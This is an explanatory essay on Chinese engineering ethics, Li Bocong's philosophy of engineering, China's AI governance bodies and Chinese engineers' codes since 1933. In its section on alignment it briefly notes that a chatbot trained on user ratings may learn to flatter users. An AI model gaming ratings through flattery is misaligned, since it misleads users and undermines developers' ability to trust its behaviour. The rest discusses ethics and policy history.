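# Chinese engineering ethics and philosophy of technology, and their influence on AI governance

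## Where Chinese engineering ethics comes from and who writes China's AI rules

Chinese engineering ethics is the study of what the people who plan, build and run technical projects in China owe to one another and to the public. It is part of the philosophy of technology, which Chinese scholars built on Marxist theory while also drawing on Confucian thought and European, American and Japanese writers. The term "engineering ethics" is less common in China than abroad. Liu Zeyuan reports in the encyclopedia entry *Chinese Perspectives* that Chinese scholars more often speak of science and technology ethics (*keji lunli*, 科技伦理) and treat engineering as one part of it.

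The Chinese government uses that same name, science and technology ethics, for its official system of ethics rules, which covers the life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence (AI). The rules and the philosophers' work have separate histories, though the philosophers may have supplied some of the rules.

### From the dialectics of nature to a philosophy of technology

In his unfinished book *Dialectics of Nature*, Friedrich Engels argued that nature, like society, changes through the conflict of opposed tendencies. The book was published in 1925, after his death, and reached China within a few years as part of Marxism. According to *From dialectics of nature to STS* (Gao, 2016), its ideas influenced the country's science policy system and state projects such as dams and nuclear weapons. In China, "dialectics of nature" also became the name of a field of study, roughly equivalent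 to what Western universities call philosophy of science.

In June 1956 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group for the dialectics of nature under the Marxist theorist Yu Guangyuan, and a journal followed in October. In *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, Liu Baojie (2026) traces Chinese philosophy of technology to two short papers that this journal printed in early 1957. In one, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote about method in the technical sciences. In the other, Chen Changshu, then in his mid-twenties, urged philosophers to study design, experiment and technical research as well as basic theory. Liu Baojie counts only 77 papers on science and technology among the 515 that the journal published between 1956 and 1966.

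Chinese philosophy of technology developed close to both engineering practice and political power. In a 1960 article, scholars in Harbin gave a dialectical analysis of machine tools built from standard blocks, explaining how such machines develop through the "contradictions" inside them. The article interested Mao Zedong. *Red Flag*, the Communist Party's theory journal, reprinted it, and the scholars wrote a sequel at Mao's invitation. They presented this work at a national meeting in Harbin, where the field's leaders resolved to extend the dialectics of nature from mathematics, physics and chemistry to engineering, farming and medicine.

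Chen made the philosophy of technology a separate discipline after the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976). In a founding paper, Chen (1983) called for a philosophy of technology with Chinese characteristics that would also borrow from Western philosophy and Japanese technology studies. He wanted it to guide people in remaking nature and to direct the modernisation of science and technology. Liu Baojie reproduces Chen's eight groups of questions, which range from the link between science and production to the social position of engineers. None mentions ethics or responsibility. Chen did ask philosophers to study the value of technology, but he meant its worth to the economy, to science and to society at large, including medicine, defence and the environment.

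The first national conference on the philosophy of technology met in November 1985 at Chengdu University of Science and Technology, where participants decided to form a specialist society. Liu Baojie dates the discipline's institutional life from this meeting. The field soon centred on three technical universities in north-east China, whose philosophers became known as the Northeast School. Their main subject was innovation. When Northeastern University began publishing a series of books by its doctoral graduates in 2001, five of the first ten were about technological innovation. Ethics came later in the series, with two books from 2007, one on the ethical regulation of modern technology and the other on American engineering ethics.

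The delay was partly political. Liu Zeyuan, a leading member of the Northeast School, recalls that ethics was prohibited as a topic during the Cultural Revolution. Scholars returned to it after 1978, first through translations such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. General books on the ethics of science and technology followed in 1989, and the earliest Chinese book on engineering ethics that Liu lists dates from 2001.

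By then Chinese philosophers had regular contact with American colleagues. In an interview, the philosopher Li Bocong describes how this contact began (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Chinese Context and Future Directions in Philosophy of Engineering*). In 1992 he helped organise the first Sino-US seminar on science, technology and society at the graduate school of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Stephen Cutcliffe lectured on the history of technology and Carl Mitcham on its philosophy. Two years later Li went to Lehigh University in Pennsylvania as a visiting scholar, and Mitcham gave him copies of his books. Mitcham distinguishes an engineering tradition in the philosophy of technology, which examines technology from the inside and mostly with sympathy, from a humanities tradition, which questions it from outside. Li says this work has had a significant influence in China.

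The contact lasted, and Li later edited *Philosophy of Engineering, East and West* (2018) with Mitcham and two others. The book has chapters by Chinese, American and European authors. Foreign ideas had arrived before the 1992 seminar, however. Chen's 1983 paper already cites a German-edited collection on the philosophy of technology, a survey of American work and several Japanese sources. The seminar added personal ties, which matter for working out who learned what from whom.

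Scholars disagree about how much of the Marxist foundation survives. Gao says the dialectics of nature gradually declined after Western science and technology studies arrived. Liu Baojie sees a marked return to Marx in the past decade, with philosophers using Marx's notebooks on machinery to interpret digital technology. Liu Baojie teaches in a school of Marxism and recommends this return, so his account is probably best read partly as an argument for it.

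### *Gongcheng* and "engineering"

The Chinese word for engineering, *gongcheng* (工程), does not exactly match the English one. English dictionaries define "engineering" mainly as a field of study or a practical activity, but Chinese has a separate word for the field of study, *gongchengxue*. *Gongcheng* on its own first suggests a project under construction. Li Bocong's examples are the Three Gorges dam, the Baosteel steelworks and the railway from Qinghai to Tibet, all of which an English speaker would call projects. Officials use the word even more broadly, as in the "vegetable basket *gongcheng*", a programme to supply cities with vegetables.

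Li thinks this difference has shaped philosophy. In a paper with colleagues, he suggests that a Chinese philosopher who hears the word pictures a building site, while a Western one may picture teachers and students in an engineering college. He then argues that the Chinese language made it easier to start a philosophy of engineering that did not treat engineering as applied science.

This explanation of intellectual history is hard to test. Li admits that the contrast is not absolute and that he has read only a limited part of the English literature, and English speakers also talk about projects. But the word does make a practical difference to ethics. If engineering means a profession learned at college, engineering ethics starts with the individual engineer and a professional code. If it means a project such as a dam, the ethics also covers the official who approved it, the investor, the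 manager and the workers on the site. Li Bocong's philosophy of engineering starts from that wider group. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) also look beyond the individual engineer in *Engineering Management Ethics in the Context of Engineering Practice in China*, arguing that the ethics of managing projects has lagged behind the rapid growth of construction.

### Zhu Qin's map of the field

In *Engineering ethics studies in China*, an early guide for English-speaking readers, the engineering ethicist Zhu Qin (2010) describes the field as a dialogue between traditionalism and modernism. Traditionalism refers to older Chinese value systems concerning engineering, and modernism to perspectives influenced partly by Marxism and partly by the more industrialised nations from which China acquired technology. Zhu expects some non-Chinese readers to find the pair "too simple" but keeps it because Chinese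 scholars commonly think in these terms. That is a good reason to use the distinction when following their debates, but a weaker reason to rely on it when deciding where an idea came from.

One difficulty is that modernism includes both Marxism and the Western professional ethics that Chinese Marxists often resisted. American codes of ethics are written for a profession that governs itself, whereas in China the state has supervised the engineering societies. In later work with Jesiek, Zhu used a finer division into three frameworks, Confucianism, Marxism and economic pragmatism (Zhu and Jesiek 2014). Economic pragmatism is the habit, associated with the reformist leader Deng Xiaoping, of judging technology by what it contributes to growth.

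Guo and Radder (2020), in *The Chinese Practice-Oriented Views of Science and Their Political Grounds*, argue that from antiquity to the present Chinese governments and scholars have valued science mainly for its usefulness, especially to the state. Their evidence includes a mathematical classic from about the first century CE, whose 246 problems fall under headings such as land surveying, grain and taxation, and the government's insistence since 1978 that science and technology are the primary productive forces. Their thesis is broad and concerns science more than engineering, but if it is even partly right, the idea that technology should serve the nation is neither traditional nor modern in Zhu's sense.

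*‘Engineering’ in China*, a historical essay, describes how President Jiang Zemin revived the cult of the Great Yu in 1995. Jiang was an engineer by training and an advocate of the Three Gorges dam, and Yu was a mythical tamer of floods whom emperors had honoured for centuries. The essay also shows that premodern scholars disagreed about technology. The twelfth-century official Tang Zhongyou built a bridge of twenty-five sections because he had disliked sharing a ferry with drunken passengers. The Confucian philosopher Zhu Xi accused him of spending public wealth on a trivial social problem and said he should have educated the passengers instead.

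Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Modernity and Technological Consciousness*, part of his book on technology in China, that what Europeans call modernity did not exist there. He holds that modernisation began only with the confrontation between Chinese and Western ways of thinking about technology.

Wei and Davis (2020), in *China’s Unwritten Code of Engineering Ethics*, raise a different sort of objection, about evidence. They point out that claims of a distinctively Chinese engineering ethics rest on official documents or on broad features of the culture, such as millennia of Confucianism. When they asked almost two hundred engineers in mainland China what they do and why, the answers were much like those of American engineers. A survey of that size cannot settle the matter for a country with millions of engineers, and Wei and Davis call for much more such work. Still, Zhu's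 map shows what scholars write, which may differ from what engineers think.

### Responsible innovation and alignment

Two newer ideas come from outside this history, and Liu Baojie lists both among the current topics of Chinese philosophers of technology. One is responsible innovation, a mainly European approach that took shape around 2010, much of it in connection with public research funding. Under it, innovators should anticipate the effects of their work, including unwelcome ones; reflect on their own aims and assumptions; include the public and other affected groups in the discussion; and respond by changing course when the first three give them reason to. A laboratory that consults patients about a new device but builds it as planned regardless of what they say has not met the last demand. The approach applies before a technology is finished, whereas much of older ethics and law is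 concerned with who is to blame after an accident.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It is a technical problem because developers cannot write an intention directly into a modern AI system. They train the system on examples and scores, and it may learn to earn high scores in ways nobody wanted. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them. Alignment is also a philosophical problem because what people intend can conflict with what people value. A system that faithfully carries out a harmful instruction matches one person's intention but violates many people's values. Responsible innovation addresses the conduct of people and institutions, while alignment addresses the behaviour of the system they build. In practice each depends on the other, because someone has to decide whose values an aligned system should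 follow.

### Which bodies issue what

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, has led the writing and enforcement of binding AI rules. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. According to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with the AI industry, technical standards and industrial uses, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees national ethical guidelines.

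In practice, the division is less clear. In April 2026 the industry ministry announced trial measures for AI ethics review that it had issued jointly with nine other departments, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). These followed a general policy on science and technology ethics in 2022 and trial measures for ethics review across the sciences in 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also includes the foreign, state security and public security ministries and the army among the bodies with a say in AI policy, and compares this arrangement to the United States, where no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models.

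The national expert committee on AI governance is a panel of specialists under the science ministry and does not have a regulator's powers. It issued eight principles for responsible AI in June 2019 and more detailed ethical norms in September 2021. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes such principles as mainly ethical guidance rather than statutory requirements.

Three committees write most of the technical standards that concern AI:

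- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the cyberspace administration. It published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024, which the law firm HSF Kramer lists in its tracker, and announced a working group on AI safety standards in March 2026, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reported.
- SC42 is the AI subcommittee of the national standards administration. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes discussions in seven working groups and a shift towards AI applications that bring industry tangible profits.
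- TC01 belongs to the industry ministry. It attracted over 800 member organisations in its first year, and SESEC reports that 88 of its standards had passed review by its working groups at the end of 2025.

A standard is usually voluntary until a regulator makes it compulsory or refers to it in a rule. The 2019 principles are guidance, so helping to write them is not enough to show that a scholar's ideas entered rules that companies must obey.

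### How to tell whether a scholar shaped a rule

Three kinds of evidence can connect a body of thought to a rule. The same person may have contributed to both, such as a philosopher who sits on a drafting committee. The same wording may appear first in a scholar's work and later in the rule. Or the drafters may name their sources, either in the rule itself or in an official explanation.

Named sources are the best evidence of influence, though Chinese rules tend to cite laws and Party policy more than books. People involved in both philosophy and rule-writing could have carried ideas from one to the other, but their involvement doesn't show that they did. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on superintelligence from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists several philosophers and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute as advisers. Philosophers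 and standards experts evidently know each other, but in this case the standards expert was advising the philosophers.

Similar wording alone is little proof of where a principle came from, because most of the words have several possible origins. The first of the eight principles of 2019 is that AI should be "harmonious and friendly". Harmony is a Confucian ideal, but "harmonious society" was also a Party slogan in the 2000s. Even Marxist and traditional sources are hard to tell apart. Monthly Review recounts the thesis of Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, that Marxist dialectics has a special affinity with older Chinese thought, particularly Daoism. If Needham was right, a phrase about balance or the unity of opposites could come from either tradition. Fairness and privacy appear in AI principles all over the world, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes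 that Chinese developers and researchers have begun to adapt governance measures from abroad.

Scholars can also borrow language from the state. Liu Baojie's survey ends with a call for "people-centred" governance of technology and for research on "new quality productive forces", both of which were official slogans before philosophers used them. Matching wording becomes persuasive evidence of a scholar's influence on policy when the phrase is unusual, the scholar demonstrably used it first, and someone who knew the scholar's work helped draft the policy.

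Such matches may be rare. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that academics in China debate AI governance intensely, but that much of this debate seems to have had limited influence on policy. However, officials do much of their drafting out of public view, so an adviser's contribution could leave no trace.

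## Li Bocong's philosophy of engineering and shared responsibility

Li Bocong, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, built his philosophy around *gongcheng* in the sense of a project under construction. Born in 1941, he worked for years on the theory of traditional Chinese medicine before turning to the philosophy of technology. In 1988 he published a short outline of what he called a philosophy of creation. He tried to expand it but got stuck on operations and institutions, so he put the manuscript aside and read economics for about ten years. The book came out in Chinese in 2002 and in English, with changes, in 2021.

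### Discovery, invention and creation

In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Engineering* (2021), Li treats science, technology and engineering as separate activities with different aims. Scientists discover what already exists. Inventors, who do the core work of technology, produce a device or method for the first time. Engineers turn materials into things that people use, often in large numbers. For example, Einstein's theory of stimulated emission is science, the first working laser was an invention, and setting up a factory to make laser scanners for thousands of shops is engineering.

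Li argues against the view that engineering is merely applied science. In an interview he published with colleagues, he says that people have been engineering for three million years, whereas science is at most a few thousand years old. This argument works only if making stone tools counts as engineering, and some Western scholars would date engineering from modern times. His other argument, which doesn't depend on dates, is that scientists discover things that already exist, while engineers design and build new things, such as bridges. Knowing how steel behaves is therefore not enough to decide which bridge to build, or whether to build one.

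The book's subtitle, "I create, therefore I am", is a reply to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Li holds that Descartes turned philosophers towards asking how people know the world, and he sides with Marx, who wrote that the point is to change it. On Li's view, people exist as humans by making the world they live in. Descartes, however, wanted a truth that survives every doubt, and "I think" does so because doubting it is itself thinking. Creating something doesn't give the same certainty, since a sceptic can doubt that a bridge exists. Li's maxim is better read as a proposal about what philosophers should study.

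The "I" in the maxim is also misleading, since people rarely build things like railways alone. Wang and Mitcham (2024) explain in *What Western Philosophers of Technology Might Learn from Li Bocong's Philosophy* that Li's creator acts as a member of a group and can speak for it as a "we". Li borrows here from the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between what I intend and what we intend together.

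Li also says that science pursues truth and allows no compromise, while an engineering project has to balance conflicting requirements. He cites a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who asked how much of a bridge's budget should go on beauty. The engineer's answer was generally between 5% and 30%, but very little for a bridge in remote mountains and perhaps half for an exceptional city landmark. These figures depend on what the bridge is for and what else the money could buy, so no measurement could prove them right.

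Li's contrast between scientists and engineers is a little too neat. Scientists also compromise, for instance over which questions to fund, and engineers cannot negotiate the load at which a cable snaps. But Li is right that facts alone rarely settle a design, which is why he cares so much about who decides.

### Stages and levels of a project

Li divides every project into planning, implementation and use. During planning, people set a purpose, identify constraints and choose a course of action. During implementation, they organise labour, machines and materials to carry it out. During use, other people live with the result, which may serve the original purpose, fail to serve it or have effects nobody foresaw. The stages overlap because planning can continue after implementation starts.

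Li counts the use of a product as part of engineering. Wang and Mitcham think this sets him apart from English-speaking engineers, who have mostly identified engineering with design. Li follows Marx, who held that a product realises its potential only when someone consumes it. On this view, a dam that stands up but leaves farmers downstream without water is a failure of engineering as well as of politics.

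A project can also be studied at three levels. The micro level covers individuals and firms, the meso level industries or regions, and the macro level nations and the whole world. American writers had already looked beyond the individual. *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004), for example, separated the ethics of individuals from wider questions about the profession and society. Li added the meso level, which is useful for cases such as a river polluted by twenty factories that each stay within their permits. No single firm has caused the damage, and national policy is too remote to explain it.

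### Who answers for a project

The people who carry out a project form what Li calls an engineering community. He models the idea on the scientific community described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, but points out that scientists have similar training and a common aim, truth. An engineering community includes engineers, workers, investors, managers and other stakeholders, who have different training and aims. Li compares it to a bulldozer, with workers as the blade, managers as the steering wheel, engineers as the engine and investors as the fuel.

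Li distinguishes these project teams from professional communities such as trade unions and engineering societies, each of which defends the interests of one group. These groups' interests may clash inside a project. Wang and Mitcham mention disputes among technical staff, workers and investors about how much to spend on safety.

Li argues that when a group acts, the group must answer for what it does. In *Several Theoretical Problems in Engineering Ethics*, Li (2006) observes that for two thousand years ethics has assumed that the responsible party is an individual. He uses pollution to show what this assumption misses. Engineers have a professional responsibility for pollution that they cannot shirk, but he thinks it unrealistic to place all the blame on their consciences. The responsible party is usually a firm, together with the institutions that let it pollute. Investors who wanted a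 cheaper plant and managers who approved it are also responsible, and the people who buy and use its products may be too, to a lesser degree.

Li places most of this responsibility before any accident. He complains that people tend to think of responsibility as something to assign afterwards, and wants ethics to concentrate on decisions. The 2006 paper blames economists for part of the problem. They turned Jeremy Bentham's ethical principle of maximising happiness into one of maximising utility, which many of them then interpreted narrowly as profit, and managers came to treat engineering decisions as purely economic.

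Li's remedy is to include the people with a stake in a project in the decision. He explains this using John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Li says the veil must be lifted when people plan an actual project, because their differences matter. Those who live beside a proposed plant have interests the planners may have overlooked, and they know things about the place that no expert does. Li also says that stakeholders, as insiders, should judge whether a decision is ethical, more than outside ethicists should.

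In the interview, Li also claims that curiosity drives scientists, while engineers respond chiefly to social needs and to a sense of responsibility for meeting them. He concedes that curiosity plays some role in research and development. He offers no survey or other evidence for the claim, which uses "responsibility" in a different sense from the 2006 paper. An engineer may feel a strong duty to develop the economy and, for that reason, ignore the people a project harms.

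### The ethics of coordination

Li's ethics of coordination centres on how a community with conflicting aims should reach decisions. Li (2008), in *Categorical imperative ethics and Coordinated ethics*, contrasts it with an ethics of absolute commands, of the kind associated with Immanuel Kant. Decision-makers have to coordinate ethical with non-ethical factors, and Li describes a "double coordination", internal and external. He connects this approach with consensus and with results that benefit all sides.

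Wang and Mitcham argue that a universal rule is a poor guide to particular projects. A dam has to last far longer than a computer, for example, so its planners face different questions. Because planners have limited time, resources and knowledge, Wang and Mitcham say they should look for a satisfactory solution instead of a perfect one, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. Planners also rely on practical know-how that nobody can fully write down as rules, and they should not let any one consideration dominate, whether cost, technology, politics or ethics itself.

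Wang and Mitcham argue that Li's ethics is broader than professional ethics. Engineering ethics began in the United States in the 1970s as ethics for professional engineers. They credit it with making engineers more aware of their duties and improving their education, but it covers only engineers' conduct. Li's ethics concerns which decisions, policies and values are morally desirable in a project, so it also applies to politicians, investors, salespeople and consumers.

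Wang, who wrote her doctorate under Li, and Mitcham, who has known him since 1992, are well-informed advocates. Their case about scope is sound. Their claim that Chinese engineers have found Western codes inadequate is weaker, because they give no data for it. Wei and Davis's survey suggests otherwise, since Chinese engineers answered much as American ones do. Li also does not reject professional ethics. In *On Several Questions of the Target and the Range of Engineering Ethics*, Li (2006) tells Chinese scholars to pursue both a narrow and a broad engineering ethics, with more attention to the broad one.

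The advice not to let ethics dominate is the most troubling part. If ethics is one factor among several, a planner might accept a few injuries in exchange for a lower price. A defender could answer that some moral demands belong among the fixed constraints that Li has planners identify at the start, along with the strength of the soil. A ban on knowingly endangering workers would then limit the planner's options and would not be negotiable. This answer is coherent, but it restores some of the absolute commands that Li hoped to do without.

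### A hiring algorithm that discriminates

Suppose a large employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The supplier trains it on ten years of the employer's hiring records, and it ranks women below equally able men.

At the planning stage, the employer's managers decided that the project should make recruitment cheaper. They also accepted that a good candidate was someone like the people earlier managers had hired and promoted. If those managers favoured men, the bias was in the project before any engineer wrote code. No job applicants took part in the decision.

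Planners also have to say what fairness means. Wang Dazhou (2025), in *From Engineering Ethics to Ethical Engineering*, notes that computer scientists have dozens of mathematical definitions, and two common ones can conflict. Demographic parity requires the software to select the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires suitable candidates to have the same chance of selection in each group, and likewise for unsuitable ones. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 places on a shortlist, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable by the employer's measure. Software that picks exactly those 80 people satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 50% of the men and only 30% of the women. Demographic parity would require 40 of each, which means replacing ten men who are suitable by that measure with ten women who are not. But if past managers underrated women, the figure of 30 is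 wrong, and those ten women may be just as good as the men they replace.

This is the kind of balancing Li has in mind. With these numbers, software could meet both definitions only if suitable candidates were no more likely to be selected than unsuitable ones, which would make the software useless. Someone therefore has to choose, and Wang Dazhou, a colleague of Li's, asks whether that should be the engineers, the company, regulators or the public.

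During implementation, the engineers might delete the applicants' sex from the data and find that the bias persists, because career breaks and college names carry much the same information. They need time to test for this, but the supplier's managers control the schedule, and its investors may be pressing for a launch.

Then recruiters start using the rankings. The supplier may have sold the software as an aid to judgement, but a recruiter with 2,000 applications will probably read only the top 50. The women the software rejects never get the chance to show they could do the job, so the mistake will not show up in the employer's later records.

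The example so far involves only two firms, which is the micro level. At the meso level, if most employers in an industry buy the same product, a woman whom the software rejects for one job is likely to be rejected by most of the others too. At the macro level, legislators decide what counts as discrimination and whether applicants have a right to an explanation. Wang Dazhou adds that parts that are fair on their own can be unfair in combination, so testing the ranking software alone may not be enough.

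Under Li's theory, the employer's managers would be responsible for the purpose and the records, the supplier for its testing, and the engineers for telling their managers what the tests found. Investors would be responsible for pressure to cut the tests short, recruiters for how they use the rankings, and lawmakers for the rules.

An ethics of the individual engineer would start with the engineer who first sees the skewed test results. Professional codes in the United States put public safety, health and welfare first. On that basis, the engineer should warn the employer, refuse to approve the software if the warning has no effect and, in a serious case, report the problem outside the company. This approach has an advantage over Li's account because it tells a particular person what to do and gives them a reason to resist a manager. But it depends on someone noticing the problem, and an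 engineer who only cleans the data may never see the rankings. Even if one engineer refuses, the supplier can assign another.

The 1986 *Challenger* disaster, a standard case in engineering ethics courses, supports both accounts. Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather, as their professional duty required. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Without the duty to speak, perhaps nobody would have raised the alarm, but a code for engineers did not cover the people who made the decision.

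### Diluted responsibility and dissent

Some Chinese scholars fear that nobody will take responsibility if everyone shares it. Wang Qinge (2026), in *From Divergence to Convergence*, reports an argument by Cheng Zhibo and Meng Fanhui that major projects in the digital age leave a "responsibility gap". They argue that the engineering community shields those who are to blame, because nobody can trace a collective failure back to individuals. In the hiring case, the supplier can blame the employer's records, the employer can blame the supplier's software, and the recruiters can say that they followed the ranking, and each would be partly right.

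The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He later proposed giving particular people or bodies the task of keeping an organisation's lines of accountability clear, an idea Wang Qinge also describes. In the example, a named executive at the employer would have to approve the definition of fairness, and another at the supplier would have to sign the test results. If the software discriminated, both would already have accepted responsibility for their part.

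Li could adopt this without changing his theory. He never says that all members of a community are equally responsible. His pollution example names a firm and its surrounding institutions, both of which a government can reform. He also places responsibility in decisions, and we can usually identify who made them. This is a good reply to the charge of dilution, though much of it comes from Thompson. Li is clearer about who should take part in a decision than about how to divide the blame when it goes wrong. Fang and colleagues instead make managers the central figures of engineering ethics in China. That at least puts duties on the people with authority, although a manager can also lack the power to stop a project.

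Dissent inside state projects is harder for Li's theory to handle. The government may be the investor, manager and regulator at once, which leaves an engineer who objects with no independent body to appeal to. Coordination works better for disagreements about how to build a dam than about whether to build it. A family that loses its village to the reservoir may not share in any result that benefits all sides. Li has also compared the engineering community to an army, with managers as commanders and workers as soldiers, who usually cannot dispute orders.

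In the interview, Li says that politics often determines whether a project goes ahead, how large it is and how quickly it is built, and that this happens in every country. In his 2006 paper, he warns that vested interests and "power groups" may resist bringing ethics into decisions. He does not say in either text what an engineer should do when such groups refuse to listen, or how to protect one who speaks out.

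Kazakova, Wang and Mitcham (2026), in *Perspectives on Modernization*, describe how socialist engineers maintained a culture of state service and how governments mobilised them for large projects. The three writers use Li's philosophy to imagine a different kind of modernisation, in which people help shape their society and are more than its raw material. They call this path hypothetical.

The best defence of Li here is his own demand that stakeholders help make decisions and judge how ethical those decisions are. Villagers facing resettlement are stakeholders, so a state that leaves them out makes a worse decision by Li's standard, because it lacks their knowledge and ignores the people best placed to judge. Objections sometimes stop projects in China. Wang Qinge notes that plans for hydropower on the Nu River came to a halt over possible ecological damage, while the resettlement for the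 Three Gorges dam remains in dispute.

Li's theory thus gives critics grounds for calling a state project wrong, but it gives an engineer on the project much less help in deciding whether to refuse an order. Wang Qinge recommends combining the two traditions, so that engineers exercise professional judgement at critical points within institutions based on collective ethics. That seems right for state projects, provided those institutions let engineers refuse orders.

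### The Academy of Engineering and Li's remarks on AI

Li developed much of this theory while working with engineers. After his book appeared in 2002, he began working with members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the national body to which leading engineers are elected, and especially with Yin Ruiyu, who then directed its engineering management division. The division has continuously supported research projects on the philosophy of engineering since 2004. Li first said the collaboration had lasted "twenty to thirty years", but *Correction* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed this to twenty years.

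The collaborators produced a general book, *Philosophy of Engineering*, now in its fourth edition, and further volumes on the evolution, methods and knowledge of engineering. The academy also funded *Research on engineering ethics in perspective of engineering community* (2013), which calls for an ethics that goes beyond the engineer's personal responsibility. Wang and Mitcham say that no other national academy of engineering has sponsored philosophy as much. The nearest parallel they find is the Association of German Engineers, which brought engineers and philosophers together after the Second World War.

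Li thinks engineers and philosophers needed each other. He says many engineers believe they can do without philosophy, and few philosophers take an interest in engineering. The collaboration gave his ideas an audience among senior engineers that most philosophers never get. It is unclear whether those ideas influenced AI policy. "Shared responsibility" is one of the eight national AI principles of 2019, but the phrase is too common to be evidence of his influence, and the joint books are about engineering in general.

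Li has been cautious about AI. When interviewers asked him in May 2025 about the most challenging socio-technical problem of the time, he distinguished intelligence from wisdom. He said that living things have knowledge and intelligence, but humans also have wisdom and can create. He added that people who forget this will go wrong on many questions about AI. He did not define wisdom or say whether a machine could ever acquire it. He told the interviewers that he was still learning about the subject and had only preliminary thoughts.

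## Chinese engineers' codes since 1933 and the teaching of engineering ethics

Li Bocong wants an ethics that covers more people than a code for engineers does. Chinese engineers have been writing such codes since 1933, when the Chinese Institute of Engineers produced the first. Two older societies had formed the institute in August 1931, and it remained the country's only general engineering society until 1949.

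### Whom the codes put first

The 1933 code had six rules, all prohibitions. The blog post *Chapter 16 Ethical Awareness in Chinese Professional Engineering Societies* (2023), a summary of a chapter by Cao, Su and Hu, gives them in English. Engineers were not to neglect their duties, give or take undue rewards, push colleagues out, harm colleagues' reputation or work, compete by despicable means, or spread false information and behave without dignity. Most of these rules protect colleagues and the standing of the profession. The rules on duty and rewards also benefit employers and clients, but the code names neither group and does not mention the public. Cao, Su and Hu find little in the code that is specific to engineers.

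The code does not mention the nation either, which is surprising because Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931. *A Study on the Engineer's Day in the Republic of China* (Li Haitao, 2019) quotes the institute's announcement in 1933 that the survival of the nation depended on whether engineers would struggle for it. Perhaps the members saw patriotism as the purpose of their society, and the code as a way to stop engineers from cheating one another.

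In October 1941, during the war with Japan, the institute rewrote the code at its annual meeting in Guiyang. Li Haitao reprints the Chinese text, which has eight rules. The first four concern the state. Engineers were to follow the government's policy of building an economy for national defence and carry out the industrial plan of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the republic. They were to put the nation's interests above everything and willingly sacrifice their freedom. They were also to promote industrialisation and standardise industry to suit defence and people's livelihood. The fifth rule covers the dignity of the profession, the seventh covers cooperation with colleagues, and the eighth recommends tidy and simple habits. The reference to people's livelihood is the closest the code comes to mentioning the public interest, and none of the rules mentions public safety.

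Peng and Huang (2024), in *Research on the Thought of "Saving the Nation by Engineering"*, explain the new order as wartime mobilisation. The institute wanted political backing, and the government wanted engineers. The institute set Engineers' Day on the supposed birthday of Yu, the legendary tamer of floods. When an education official asked the historian Gu Jiegang for the date, Gu replied that Yu was a mythical figure, but that people in western Sichuan celebrated his birthday on 6 June. The government made the day official in 1943. At the Shanghai celebration in 1946, everyone present recited the eight rules.

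The institute moved to Taipei after 1949, so the later versions of its code belong to Taiwan. In 1976 it reworded the creed so that engineers would sacrifice their "small ego" instead of their freedom. In 1996 it wrote a new text with four headings: society, the profession, clients and employers, and colleagues. The first duty to society is to obey the law, protect public safety and promote well-being. Society thus replaced the nation, which had come first since 1941, and colleagues, who came first in 1933, were now last.

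Nothing similar happened on the mainland. Cao, Su and Hu examined the constitutions of 48 engineering societies there and found that most had no separate code of ethics. The constitutions largely repeated a model text from the Ministry of Civil Affairs, with aims such as obeying state law and serving economic and scientific development. Even the societies for coal mining, food processing and paper making paid little attention to safety or pollution. In 2001 the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, in which China had been active for twenty years, completed a model code that puts public safety first. Cao, Su and Hu found little sign of this code in 38 of the 48 constitutions. The China Computer Federation, the society closest to AI among the 48, did have a code, but it dealt mainly with academic research.

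Cao, Su and Hu conclude from the constitutions that these societies put more weight on doing things right than on doing the right thing. They acknowledge that the documents reflect the government's requirements more than engineers' own professional outlook and may not fully represent members' ethical views. They still think such documents matter because they guide how engineers behave.

### Did China have an engineering ethics of its own?

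In *Engineering Ethics in China*, Zhang and Davis (2018) draw on Chinese archives to argue that the people who wrote China's engineering codes learned from Western codes but also departed from them inventively. Some Chinese codes, for example, listed only what engineers should do, not what they should avoid. Others had unusual content, such as a duty to protect local culture. Zhang and Davis reject the view, held by some writers, that professional codes are an English-speaking export unlikely to take root elsewhere.

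The 1933 code cannot be the first example, because all its rules are prohibitions. The 1941 and 1996 codes fit much better, and the 1996 code also asks engineers to preserve "cultural assets". The case for originality is therefore stronger for the later codes. The 1941 code is most distinctive for its devotion to the state, which a wartime government had good reason to encourage. Zhang and Davis are right that it was not just a copy, but an original code may still do little to protect the public.

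Guo argued in 2009 that engineering ethics as such does not exist in China, partly because Chinese engineers had no explicit codes. The claim about codes is wrong historically, since the 1933 code was explicit, but it is fairly accurate for the mainland in 2009. Whether engineering ethics was also absent depends on whether engineers can share standards that their professional societies have never written down.

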